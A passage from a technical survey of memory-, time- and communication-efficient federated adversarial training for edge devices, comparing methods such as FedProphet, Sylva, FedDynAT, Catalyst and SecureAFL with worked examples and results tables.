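FedProphet's condition for robustness connects the modules by the size of these changes. Let $z_m$ be the output of module $m$, let $\epsilon_0$ be the permitted change to the image, and let there be $M$ modules. Every module before the last must satisfy

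$$\max_{\|\delta_{m-1}\|\le\epsilon_{m-1}}\big\|z_m(z_{m-1}+\delta_{m-1})-z_m(z_{m-1})\big\|\le\epsilon_m$$

When the input to module $m$ changes by at most $\epsilon_{m-1}$, its output must change by at most $\epsilon_m$. The last module's loss must rise by at most a fixed amount $c_M$ when its input changes by at most $\epsilon_{M-1}$. If both conditions hold, no permitted change to the image can raise the full network's loss by more than $c_M$.

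Suppose a network has three modules. No permitted change to the image moves the first module's output by more than 0.5, and no change of up to 0.5 in its input moves the second module's output by more than 0.7. The network is robust if the third module resists changes of up to 0.7. If it resists changes only up to 0.4, the network is no longer guaranteed to be robust, even though each module passed its own test.

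A module can have a low exit loss under attack and still fail to meet the condition. If it outputs two features and the extra layer uses only the first, an attack could shift the second by 100 without affecting the exit loss, and the next module might depend on that second feature. Training the module to minimise the shift directly would solve this, but the device would have to keep the activations for the clean and altered inputs at the same time, which increases memory use as much as doubling the minibatch.

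FedProphet instead adds a penalty on the size of the output to the exit loss:

$$l_m=\frac{\mu}{2}\|z_m\|^2+\text{classification loss of the extra layer}$$

The penalty makes the exit loss curve upwards in every direction, including directions that the extra layer ignores. A large shift in any feature then raises the exit loss, so a module whose exit loss stays low under attack cannot have shifted far. If no attack raises the exit loss by more than $c_m$, and $g_m$ is the size of the loss gradient at the module's output, the shift is at most

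$$\frac{g_m}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c_m}{\mu}+\frac{g_m^2}{\mu^2}}$$

This bound is too loose to tell us much about the networks Tang and colleagues trained, because it grows as the penalty weakens. With $g_m=0$ and $c_m=0.5$, a penalty of $\mu=1$ limits the shift to 1, but the $\mu=10^{-5}$ used in their experiments limits it only to 316. Penalties of $10^{-4}$ or more could disrupt training and even make it diverge. The classification loss usually adds some curvature, so the real shifts are probably much smaller, but the proof doesn't account for that curvature.

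FedProphet also trains against smaller changes than the condition requires, because training against the full ones lowered accuracy or failed. Once a module is finished, the clients measure how far attacks shift its output. The server averages these shifts and multiplies the average by a factor that can start at about 0.3. It adjusts the factor each round by comparing clean and adversarial accuracy. For example, if the network had 75% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy when the previous module finished, the ratio was 1.5. The server raises the factor by 0.1 if the ratio rises more than 5% above that, since robustness is then falling behind, and lowers it by 0.1 if the ratio drops more than 5% below. The evidence for FedProphet's robustness comes from its test results, and the theory serves as a guide to the design.

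A module trained on its exit loss may learn something the full network doesn't need. Tang and colleagues also address this risk, proving that the gradients of the exit loss and the full loss cannot differ much if both losses are smooth and hardly respond to changes in the features. But this is partly because both gradients are then small, and two small gradients can still point in different directions.

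#### Using the stronger devices

Devices with spare memory and time, which Tang and colleagues call "prophets", train the current module together with some later ones, so the loss they train on is closer to that of the full network. A device can train more modules as long as they fit in its memory and it finishes no later than the slowest client finishes a single module, so the extra work doesn't delay the round.

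For example, the fourth to seventh modules of VGG16 need 2.4, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 billion operations for one forward pass, or 6.6 billion in total. While the slowest client trains the fourth module, a client three times as fast can perform 7.2 billion operations, so it can train all four modules together if it has roughly 163 MB free. A client that is only twice as fast can perform 4.8 billion, which is enough for the fourth and fifth modules.

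### What FedProphet saves and where it falls short

Tang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random each round. Around 80% of each client's data came from about a fifth of the classes. Clients trained with ten PGD steps and a bound of 8/255, and the tests used twenty steps. The researchers emulated each client's device by drawing a processor from a list, with its memory, speed and storage bandwidth, and then reducing its available memory to at most 20% of the total, as if other apps were running. In the balanced setting every device was equally likely to be drawn, and in the unbalanced setting weak ones were more likely.

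FedProphet cut both VGG16 and ResNet34 into seven modules. The largest VGG16 module needs 59.3 MB, compared with 302 MB for the whole network, and the largest ResNet34 module needs 221.6 MB instead of 1,130 MB. The table compares FedProphet with full FAT, in which weak clients train the whole network by swapping. Accuracies are in per cent, with adversarial accuracy measured under PGD.

| Setting | Clean: full FAT | Clean: FedProphet | Adversarial: full FAT | Adversarial: FedProphet | Speed-up |
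|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 79.74 | 77.79 | 56.76 | 59.22 | 2.4× |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 79.74 | 76.47 | 56.76 | 59.51 | 1.9× |
| Caltech-256, balanced | 46.56 | 45.04 | 19.76 | 19.74 | 10.8× |
| Caltech-256, unbalanced | 46.56 | 43.39 | 19.76 | 14.93 | 7.7× |

Tang and colleagues claim that FedProphet keeps "almost the same" accuracy and robustness as full FAT. This is true in the first three settings, and on CIFAR-10 FedProphet is slightly more robust. But on Caltech-256 with mostly weak devices, it loses 4.8 points of adversarial accuracy, about a quarter of what full FAT achieves. It is still much more robust there than the partial-training methods, the best of which reached 6.54%. However, the small Caltech-256 network reached 13.49% with ordinary FAT and about the same memory. In this setting, FedProphet's main advantage over the smaller network is clean accuracy,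 where it leads by almost 18 points.

The shortage of strong devices probably explains the drop. When Tang and colleagues made every client train one module at a time, whatever its capacity, adversarial accuracy on Caltech-256 fell to 7.93% and clean accuracy to 14.67%. On CIFAR-10 the same change lowered adversarial accuracy by only about two points. So on a hard dataset the method needs a fair number of capable devices, and a federation of only low-capacity sensors might not benefit much.

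The speed-ups come from avoiding swapping and are largest where swapping takes longest. Training is still slow. FedProphet took about 26 hours of emulated time on CIFAR-10 with balanced devices and 50 hours with unbalanced ones. The Caltech-256 runs took 10 and 17 hours, but the devices listed for that dataset were mostly laptop and desktop graphics cards with 4 to 16 GB of memory. None of these times was measured on real phones, which may slow down when they get hot or drop out before they finish.

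### Training a small add-on to a large model

Instead of training a large network in pieces, a client can start from one that somebody else has already trained and change only a small part of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, LoRA replaces $xW$ with

$$xW+xAB$$

where $A$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $B$ a short, wide one. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, $A$ is 768 × 4 and $B$ is 4 × 768, which makes 6,144 trainable weights, about 1% of the original. The device still has to hold $W$, but it needs no gradients or momentum for it.

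In *Sylva*, Qi, Zhan and colleagues (2025) first tested whether adversarial training works with so few trainable weights. They used three sizes of vision transformer (ViT), all with ordinary training on a large public image set. For the middle size, ViT-B, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights from 84.84 to 2.06 million and memory from 4.86 GB to 3.14 GB. It also raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.02% to 61.14% and clean accuracy from 64.37% to 69.73%. With fewer weights to adjust, the model may keep more of what it learned from the public images.

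The result did not hold for ResNet18, a small conventional network, where LoRA lowered adversarial accuracy from 54.36% to 48.22% and clean accuracy from 62.05% to 59.35%. Low-rank training seems to need a large model with knowledge worth keeping, which takes more memory to begin with. ViT-B with LoRA still needs about ten times as much memory as Tang and colleagues' VGG16 does in full.

Sylva uses LoRA in two phases. In the first, clients train adversarially and upload only their LoRA weights, which the server averages, giving more influence to clients whose weights are close to those of others. Each client keeps its own final layer so that its model fits the classes it sees most. In the second phase, each client trains a few layers on clean images to recover ordinary accuracy. It chooses these layers by trying many combinations to find where this training harms robustness least. The search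 adds computation that the client can't easily skip, since using 50 trials instead of 300 lowered the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy from 59.03% to 53.98% and its adversarial accuracy from 55.03% to 49.24%.

Lorica, the same group's extension of Sylva, replaces this search with small trainable switches that decide which layers to change. It also freezes $A$ and trains only $B$, a variant called LoRA-FA, which halves the trained weights to 1.04 million. LoRA-FA saves more memory on activations, because computing the gradient for $A$ means storing the layer's full input $x$, which is 768 numbers per image patch, while the gradient for $B$ needs only $xA$, which is 4. With LoRA-FA, adversarial training of ViT-B takes 1.57 GB of memory instead of 4.86 GB.

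That 68% saving is for the fine-tuning technique alone. The complete Lorica method needs 2.73 GB for the same network, a saving of 44%. A developer deciding whether the method fits on a device needs the 2.73 GB figure. Unlike Sylva, Lorica also includes a filter for updates from malicious clients.

#### Measurements on real hardware

Qi and colleagues timed Sylva on five real machines. Four had desktop graphics cards, one of them in a kit for simulating self-driving cars. The fifth was a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer with 32 GB of memory that some manufacturers build into vehicles. The table gives results for the Orin, the slowest of the five, with times for one pass through the training data. Full FAT trains and uploads all the weights.

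| Network | Memory: full FAT | Memory: Sylva | Training time: full FAT | Training time: Sylva | Upload: full FAT | Upload: Sylva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (small) | 1.04 GB | 0.89 GB | 990 s | 820 s | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| ViT-B (medium) | 4.86 GB | 3.14 GB | 1,130 s | 910 s | 13.8 s | 0.8 s |
| ViT-L (large) | 11.43 GB | 6.63 GB | 2,410 s | 1,700 s | 48.2 s | 1.1 s |

Upload times improve the most. Uploads are about 44 times faster for the largest model, close to the fiftyfold reduction that Qi and colleagues claim, but hardly change for the smallest. These uploads went over a fast local network. At 1 MB per second, the speed McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones in 2016, sending all the weights of ViT-B would take almost six minutes, and sending the LoRA weights would take about eight seconds.

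Training time falls by only 17 to 29%, because at every PGD step the device still has to run the image through the whole frozen network and trace the gradient back to the pixels. LoRA avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is a small part of the total work. Qi and colleagues trained ViT-B for 50 rounds, with five passes through the data in each. If every pass took 910 seconds, an Orin would need about 63 hours. That is feasible for a parked car with a power supply, but hard to imagine on a phone.

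Sylva is designed for vehicles. Qi and colleagues assume that a few well-protected cars collect data and train the defence, and that other cars in the same region then use the finished model. This keeps weak and untrustworthy clients out of the training. All the clients must run the same network, which Qi and colleagues see as a limitation because cars stay on the road for around 18 years, so their hardware varies.

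#### How far to trust the robustness scores

With ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, Sylva reached 55.03% adversarial accuracy, while a standard adversarial training method combined with FedAvg reached 43.39%. The 15 clients had fairly similar data, which makes the task easier.

A more serious problem with the tests is that some models scored higher under attack than on unaltered images. One baseline had 39.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 42.50% under PGD. On CIFAR-100, Sylva itself had 26.95% clean accuracy and 27.63% under the one-step attack FGSM. A worst-case attacker could never raise accuracy, because it can leave an image unchanged if the model already gets it wrong. The attacks must therefore have turned some wrong answers into right ones, which suggests they were far from the worst case. Qi and colleagues did not include AutoAttack, which most of the other FAT papers use. The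 savings in memory and upload time don't depend on these scores, but the claimed gains in robustness need a stricter test.

### Leaving adversarial training to the strong devices

*Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021) proposes FedRBN, a method in which only devices with enough memory train adversarially, while the others train on clean images. FedRBN then transfers robustness to the other devices through the statistics in the adversarially trained devices' batch normalisation layers.

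A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Attacks shift these statistics. Suppose a feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial ones. If an attack pushes the feature to 5, a layer using the clean statistics outputs (5 − 2) / 1 = 3, an unusually high value that may cause errors in later layers. With the adversarial statistics, it outputs (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, well within the normal range. A weak device can copy the adversarial statistics from a strong one using almost no memory or compute, since each feature has only two.

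When Tang and colleagues tested FedRBN against FedProphet, most of their simulated clients lacked the memory for adversarial training. FedRBN had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods, at 84.81% on CIFAR-10 with balanced devices, but its accuracy under PGD was only 42.88%, compared with 56.76% for full FAT. On Caltech-256, its accuracy was 78.38% on clean images, 3.14% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

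These results come from a paper that proposes a rival method and tests FedRBN in a setting that is hard for it. FedRBN may do better when most clients are strong. But the results are consistent with the earlier FADE experiment, in which adversarial accuracy also fell sharply when only a fifth of the clients trained adversarially. Correcting the statistics changes how the network scales its features, but most clients still contribute weights trained without adversarial examples.

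Sharing normalisation statistics may also affect privacy, because they describe the data they were computed from. *SAFE*, the federated system for brain-computer interfaces, recomputes the statistics for each batch on the client and never uploads them, partly to prevent anyone from using them to reconstruct brain signals. Such a system could not use FedRBN without modification.

### Cutting the number of attack steps

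The cheapest change is to make the adversarial examples with fewer steps, which saves computation on any device but does nothing for memory. Qi and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in Sylva on CIFAR-10:

| PGD steps in training | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.04 | 61.26 |
| 5 | 52.16 | 60.64 |
| 10 | 55.03 | 59.03 |
| 15 | 56.96 | 56.89 |

Going from ten steps to three cuts the number of passes to a little over a third and lowers adversarial accuracy by seven points. With the same change in Lorica, the drop on traffic signs was less than two points. For a slow device, three to five steps may be a sensible compromise, provided the developers check the drop on their own data.

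SAFE uses a single FGSM step. It partly makes up for the weaker attack by also perturbing the model's weights during training, which trains the model to tolerate small errors in them. The weight perturbation adds one pass, so SAFE needs three passes per example, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD.

Single-step training has a known failure called catastrophic overfitting. At first, robustness against one-step and multi-step attacks rises together. Then, sometimes within a single pass through the data, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or improves. The model has learned to defeat that particular attack. With a bound of 8, FGSM tests a change of 8 but never one of 4, so a network can learn to give the right answer at the edge of the permitted range and still fail halfway there. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model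 looks robust because some gradient-based attacks fail on it, although others succeed.

A client that both trains and tests with FGSM would see its scores improve during the collapse, so someone has to run a multi-step attack on the model from time to time to detect it. The server can do this after each round if it has some labelled data of its own, and a few hundred images are enough to reveal a drop in accuracy to near zero. Otherwise, the clients have to run the test, which uses some of the computation they saved by training with FGSM.

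## Rounds, slow devices and stale updates

Some devices take longer than others to run adversarial training, even when they all have enough memory for it. Ordinary federated learning is synchronous. The server waits for every chosen client before averaging their updates, so each round takes as long as the slowest client.

Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, modelled the time a client takes as

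$$T=T_{\text{comm}}+C+n\,t$$

where $T_{\text{comm}}$ is the time to download and upload the model, $C$ is a fixed overhead for starting and stopping, $n$ is the number of training examples and $t$ is the time per example. They based the model on observations of real deployments. In their main simulation, a typical client needed about 15 seconds for communication, 20 for overhead and 0.2 per example.

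For example, three phones might each have 100 images and the same 35 seconds of fixed overhead. Ten-step PGD needs eleven passes per image, which multiply only the last term, $n\,t$.

| Phone | Time per image, ordinary training | One pass through the data, ordinary training | One pass through the data, ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 s | 45 s | 145 s |
| Medium | 0.2 s | 55 s | 255 s |
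| Slow | 0.6 s | 95 s | 695 s |

PGD lengthens the round from 95 seconds to 695, and the fast phone's idle time from 50 seconds to 550. The slow phone takes only about twice as long as the fast one in ordinary training, where fixed overhead hides much of the difference between devices, but almost five times as long with PGD.

A few slow phones are enough to delay most rounds. If one phone in twenty is slow and the server picks 50 at random, 92% of rounds include at least one slow phone. Hard and colleagues simulated training a model to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts. The median client took less than two minutes, but a synchronous round with 100 clients took half an hour on average.

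### Dropping slow devices or giving them less work

Companies that use federated learning often invite more clients than they need, use the first updates to arrive and discard the rest. This is called over-selection. They can also set a time limit and have each client train on as much data as it can within it. Hard and colleagues set the limit at the time within which 75% of clients could finish one pass through their data.

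The table shows their results for next-word prediction. FedAdam is a version of FedAvg that uses a more elaborate rule to apply the average to the shared model. The last column covers posts about mathematics or C++, which only the clients designated as stragglers had.

| Method | Simulated training time | Accuracy, all posts (%) | Accuracy, stragglers' topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, waiting for everyone | 41.5 days | 23.6 | 23.7 |
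| FedAvg, over-selection | 4.7 days | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| FedAvg, time limit | 3.3 days | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| FedAdam, waiting for everyone | 41.8 days | 25.4 | 25.6 |
| FedAdam, over-selection | 3.9 days | 25.2 | 24.9 |

With FedAdam, over-selection made training ten times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. But the stragglers in this test were slow mainly because they had more data. In another test, Hard and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 only on clients whose devices were also about three times slower than the others. Over-selection generally lowered accuracy in that test, both overall and on the stragglers' data. Hard and colleagues point out that slow phones may belong to poorer users, so a speech model trained this way might make more errors with some dialects. A defence trained without those phones might be weakest on the inputs their owners see.

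Under a time limit, a device gets through less of its data with adversarial training than with ordinary training. In 60 seconds of computing, the slow phone in the example above can process all 100 of its images with ordinary training, but only nine with ten-step PGD. Fewer PGD steps would let it process more images but make the model somewhat less robust. FedProphet limits the extra modules of its strong clients in a similar way.

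### More local training and fewer rounds

The server can also reduce waiting and communication by having clients train for more local epochs (passes through their own data) between averages. This means fewer rounds but also more client drift, even in ordinary federated learning. *C2A* (2024) held the total amount of training fixed and found that accuracy fell as clients trained longer between averages.

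Shah, Dube and colleagues studied the same trade-off for FAT in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021). With five clients and one local epoch per round, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 converged within 300 rounds, while FAT took about 800. With 5 or 20 epochs per round, adversarial accuracy reached nearly the same level much sooner, but then fell significantly as training continued.

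Training longer on each client between rounds lowered robustness more than clean accuracy. With ten clients and 50 rounds, raising the number of local epochs from 20 to 50 reduced clean accuracy from 61.6% to 60.5% and adversarial accuracy from 25.4% to 21.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that the longer a client trains alone, the less its adversarial examples resemble those of other clients. Earlier work had found that adversarial examples made late in training matter most to the final model, which would explain why the damage appears late.

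Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many local epochs and reduces the number over time. In round $t$, each client trains for

$$E_t=E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}$$

epochs, rounded to a whole number. With $E_0=50$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $F=5$, clients train for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on.

FedDynAT also replaces FedAvg with FedCurv, which adds a penalty to client $k$'s loss:

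$$\lambda\sum_{j\neq k}\sum_i I_{j,i}\,(w_i-w_{j,i})^2$$

Here $w_{j,i}$ is the value that client $j$ gave weight $i$ in the previous round, and $I_{j,i}$ (the Fisher information) estimates how much client $j$'s model depends on that weight. If $I$ is 4 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving each by 0.5 adds penalties of 1 and 0.0025 respectively, before scaling by $\lambda$. Clients can therefore change weights that matter little to other clients without much penalty. Each client must upload its $I$ values along with its weights, which doubles the upload.

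Shah and colleagues gave each of five clients 92% of the images (4,600) from each of two CIFAR-10 classes and 2% (100) from each of the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with adversarial accuracy measured under PGD.

| Method | Clean, 50 rounds | Adversarial, 50 rounds | Clean, 100 rounds | Adversarial, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, fixed epochs | 67.1 | 27.8 | 64.9 | 35.0 |
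| FedCurv, fixed epochs | 66.6 | 31.0 | 65.8 | 35.2 |
| FedAvg, falling epochs | 66.5 | 34.8 | 66.8 | 35.0 |
| FedDynAT | 66.6 | 35.3 | 66.8 | 35.9 |

Most of FedDynAT's gain at 50 rounds comes from its schedule, since FedAvg with a falling number of epochs does almost as well. At 100 rounds, FedDynAT's lead in adversarial accuracy over plain FedAvg shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.9. The 50-round gap may also overstate FedDynAT's advantage, because Shah and colleagues chose the number of epochs for the fixed-schedule methods by clean accuracy, which can favour a less robust model.

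The saving in rounds is clearer. After 100 rounds, FedDynAT's scores nearly match the 67.5% clean and 36% adversarial that FAT with one local epoch reached after 800. But fewer rounds don't necessarily take less time. The slow phone from the earlier example would need more than nine hours for each of the first five rounds of the schedule above. Shah and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine, where no client was slower than another. The schedule seems better suited to a few institutions with proper servers than to phones.

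Later evidence suggests that the number of local epochs is a small part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues used the same data split and type of network, and found that cutting local epochs from ten to one raised FAT's accuracy under PGD only from 32.58% to 33.18%. Robustness still deteriorated late in training. Keeping ten epochs and reweighting the clients raised accuracy to 37.17%, although another table in the paper gives 36.17%. They explain that clients make new adversarial examples at every training step, so the bias builds up even within one epoch. They tested only fixed numbers of epochs, so a falling schedule could still help.

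### Accepting late updates

In asynchronous federated learning, the server changes the shared model as soon as any client responds, without waiting for the others, then sends that client the new version. By the time a slow client responds, the model may have changed many times, so the client's update is stale.

Servers often give stale updates less weight. If client $i$ started from version $t-\tau$ of the model and returns the change $\Delta_i$, the server computes

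$$w^{t+1}=w^{t}+s(\tau)\,\Delta_i^{\,t-\tau}$$

where $s(\tau)$ shrinks as the age $\tau$ grows. One simple choice for late updates is $s(\tau)=1/\tau$. Suppose the best value of a weight is 1. A client receives the model when the weight is 0, trains, and returns a change of +1. Meanwhile, other clients have moved the weight to 0.8 over four versions. Adding the full change would take it to 1.8, well past the best value, but adding a quarter of it gives 1.05.

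The discount also reduces what the model learns from slow devices, so it causes a milder version of the bias caused by dropping them. It doesn't solve the problem for very late updates either. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) notes that FedAsync, an early asynchronous method, beat synchronous training when the maximum staleness was small. It also cites large production deployments in which asynchronous training was substantially faster.

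Buffered aggregation is a compromise between waiting for slow devices and accepting stale updates. In FedBuff, proposed in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021), the server collects a set number of updates from whichever clients respond first, then combines them to change the model. With a buffer of one, this is ordinary asynchronous learning. A larger buffer produces fewer model versions, so updates go stale more slowly, but a buffer that is too large makes the server wait too long. In a small satellite example in *FedSpace* (2022), a buffer of two cut the largest staleness from five versions to two. In the FedBuff experiments, a buffer of ten reached the target accuracy fastest on two of the datasets.

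Hard and colleagues found that FedBuff trained quickly but became unstable when some clients were extremely late. On next-word prediction, it took 4.0 days and reached 23.4% accuracy, which was no faster and less accurate than FedAdam with over-selection.

The paper's own method, FARe-DUST, keeps the late updates without applying them directly. The server runs fast rounds with over-selection, but adds each late update to a stored total for the round it belongs to. It then applies one of these totals to the latest model to make a "teacher". Clients in later rounds train partly to imitate the teacher, and so learn indirectly from the slow clients. FARe-DUST took 3.9 days and reached 25.4% accuracy, the same as FedAdam when it waited for every client. However, each client has to download a second model and run it during training, which burdens devices already short of memory.

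Hard and colleagues trained ordinary models, but stale updates could do more harm in adversarial training, because a late client has made its adversarial examples against an old version of the model. Its update partly trains the current model to resist attacks on weaknesses that model may no longer have.

### Why lateness helps a malicious client

In the one-weight example, the shared weight is now 0.8 and its best value is 1. Honest clients with the current model send changes of about +0.2, while the honest late client sends +1. A malicious client trying to push the weight too far might also send +1. If the server rejects changes above 0.5, it loses the late client's data, but if it allows changes of up to 1, it also accepts the malicious one.

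Asynchronous training also leaves the server with less to compare. Most filters look for outliers in a batch of updates that all started from the same model, but a fully asynchronous server receives updates one at a time. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how delay affects existing filters. When malicious clients sent random noise, the error of one filter, Kardam, rose sharply once updates could be more than 20 versions old, and eventually approached that of random guessing.

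#### Comparing late updates with others of the same age

Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, proposed a method called Catalyst that compares each late update with others from the same version of the model. The developers have to choose a number $f$, the most malicious clients they expect. Training then works as follows:

1. The server waits for $2f+1$ updates to the latest version, so that honest clients are in the majority.
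2. It shrinks unusually large updates, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. It also adds a little random noise.
3. If a late update belongs to one of the last few versions (five in the experiments), the server groups it with the earlier updates to that version and checks whether it fits in.
4. The server adds the late updates that pass to the next version, discounted by age and by the share of clients that sent them.

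With 40 clients, of which at most $f=10$ are malicious, the server waits for 21 updates, so at least 11 are honest. If four late updates from two versions ago pass the check, the server multiplies their average by 1/2 for staleness and by 4/40 for their share of the clients. This reduces the average to 5% of its full size before the learning rate is applied.

Being late no longer makes an honest client suspicious, but its update still has to resemble other clients' updates. If the 11 honest clients have very different data, their updates might split into groups of six and five. Ten malicious clients sending similar updates would then form the largest group. Adversarial training makes such a split more likely because it increases client drift.

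Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after 7,000 seconds of training. In the last column, the malicious clients reversed and enlarged their updates. BASGD, an earlier asynchronous defence, sorts updates into several buffers and takes the median of the buffers' averages.

| Method | No attack | Random noise | Reversed updates |
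|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync (no defence) | 50.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Kardam | 64.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| BASGD | 42.8 | 55.5 | 39.3 |
| Catalyst | 64.6 | 62.2 | 68.7 |

FedAsync and Kardam did no better than guessing under either attack. Catalyst did better with reversed updates than with no attack, probably because of its settings. The server needed only two updates for each new version with $f=0$ and 21 with $f=10$, which gives a steadier average. In a backdoor test on handwritten digits, the backdoor worked 0.5% of the time with Catalyst and 98.5% of the time with FedAsync.

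The test was easy in one respect, because clients' computing times varied little. They followed a normal distribution with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so fewer than 1% would take more than 150 seconds. Real phones vary much more, and updates more than five versions old would be lost.

#### Estimating what absent clients would send

SecureAFL, the method of Gao and colleagues, handles one update at a time. It checks each client against its own history, using the ratio

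$$\lambda_i=\frac{\|g_i^{\text{new}}-g_i^{\text{last}}\|}{\|w^{\text{new}}-w^{\text{last}}\|}$$

The server computes a ratio by dividing the difference between the client's new update and its last one by the difference between the model versions they started from. If the updates differ by 3 and the models by 1.5, the ratio is 2. The server accepts the update if its ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the ratios so far. Lateness alone doesn't raise the ratio, because the server compares each update with the version it came from.

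The server then estimates what every other client would send if it had the current model:

$$\hat g_k=g_k^{\text{last}}+H_k\,(w^{\text{now}}-w^{\text{last}})$$

$H_k$ describes how client $k$'s gradient changes as the weights change, and the server approximates it from past updates. In the one-weight example, suppose the late client's loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Its gradient was −1 when the weight was 0, and $H$ is 1, so at a weight of 0.8 the estimate is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which is what an up-to-date client would send. The server then takes the median of the received update and all the estimates, or of the estimates alone if it rejected the update.

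SecureAFL needs both the filter and the estimates. Under an attack that adapts to the defence, it misclassified 18% of Fashion-MNIST test images. Without the filter, or with the filter but no estimates, it misclassified 90%. The filter detects abrupt changes, so a client that has been consistently harmful from the start may pass it, and the median then has to limit the damage.

Gao and colleagues prove that training converges if fewer than half the clients are malicious, delays have an upper limit and the estimates are not too far off. In practice, the estimates' average error late in training was still 59% of the size of the true update.

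On CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and delays of up to ten versions, models trained with SecureAFL misclassified 23% of test images when there was no attack, compared with 22% for undefended asynchronous training. When malicious clients sent random noise, the error rate was 30% with SecureAFL and 80% without a defence. Under the adaptive attack, the rates were 35% and 86%. Backdoors worked at most 10% of the time with SecureAFL and at least 88% of the time without a defence. Zeno++, an older method, had a slightly lower error rate, 32%, under the adaptive attack, but it requires the server to hold trusted data. On Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL stayed stable with delays of up to 50 versions.

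The experiments simulated these delays by picking a client at random and giving it a random recent version of the model. No client was consistently slow, so the experiments don't show whether SecureAFL preserves what the model learns from data found only on slow devices. SecureAFL also needs a history for every client. With 50 clients and a small network, the server used 0.456 GB of memory, but this grows with the number of clients. A phone that takes part only once or twice also has almost no history to compare. SecureAFL therefore looks more practical for a group of institutions than for phones.

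Neither Catalyst nor SecureAFL was tested with adversarial training. Both papers measure clean performance and backdoor success, and the attack labelled "PGD" in the SecureAFL results is a backdoor attack, not the method of making adversarial examples. Adversarial training could make both defences less reliable. It increases client drift, and it also requires clients to make new adversarial examples whenever the model changes, so an honest client's updates may vary more and fail SecureAFL's filter more often.

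### Getting a new defence onto devices

Delays also matter after training. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can protect every user by replacing it once, but when the model runs on phones, each phone has to download the new version. Phones that are offline, short of storage or set to block updates keep the old version, and attacks that the new one resists still work on them.

Suppose that each day, 30% of the phones still running the old version install the new one. After a week, 8% still run the old version, and after two weeks less than 1% do. But if one phone in twenty never updates, the share never falls below 5%.

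Average adversarial accuracy across all phones can hide the risk to those with an old version of the model. If 90% of phones have a new version with 50% adversarial accuracy against some attack, and the rest have an old version with 5%, the average is 45.5%. An attacker who can find the phones with the old version faces a model with only 5% adversarial accuracy. Research papers usually report adversarial accuracy for a single version of a model, so their results apply only to devices that have that version.

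In federated training, the server sends the current model only to the clients it picks for a round, so a participating phone can still have an outdated model. Many phones also download large updates only when they are charging and on wi-fi, which are the same conditions they need for training. Phones that rarely train may therefore also be the last to receive a new defence.

Developers could set an expiry date for each version, after which the phone sends its inputs to a server for checking. This would protect phones that have not updated, but only while they are online, and their users would lose the privacy of keeping their data on the device.

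## Detecting adversarial inputs on the device, and what attackers learn from the local copy

Adversarial training changes the main model, but developers can instead leave it unchanged and put a detector in front of it. The detector only has to tell whether an input looks tampered with, so it can be much smaller than the main model. A device too weak for adversarial training may still be able to run it.

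An on-device detector computes a score from the input itself or from the activations of a network's first layers. If the score is below a threshold, the device passes the input to the main model, which may run locally or in the cloud. Otherwise, the device blocks the input or escalates it, for example to a slower check on a server. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs.

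### When local detection pays

Suppose a camera sends its pictures to a classifier in the cloud. With a detector on the camera, an honest user waits for

$$t=t_D+t_T+t_C$$

where $t_D$ is the time for detection, $t_T$ for transmission and $t_C$ for inference in the cloud. Without the detector, the wait is only $t_T+t_C$. A local detector therefore makes honest users wait slightly longer, unless hostile inputs were clogging the connection. It can only save the work of sending and classifying the hostile inputs.

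Let $a$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ the share of clean inputs it stops by mistake. Checking an input takes energy $e_D$ and sending it takes $e_T$. The device checks every input, but it saves transmission only on the attacks it blocks, assuming that honest users eventually get their pictures through. If $H$ is the harm that a blocked attack would have done and $K$ the cost of a false alarm, all in the same unit, detection pays when

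$$a\,d\,(e_T+H)>e_D+(1-a)\,f\,K$$

If we count only energy and set $H$ and $K$ to zero, the condition becomes $a>e_D/(d\,e_T)$. If checking an input takes a tenth of the energy of sending it, more than 10% of all inputs must be attacks before the detector saves energy.

When fewer inputs are attacks, detection is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and the detector catches them all but also rejects 5% of the clean inputs. That makes 495 false alarms, so preventing one attack has to be worth rejecting about five clean inputs.

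### RobustEdge, a 12-kilobyte detector

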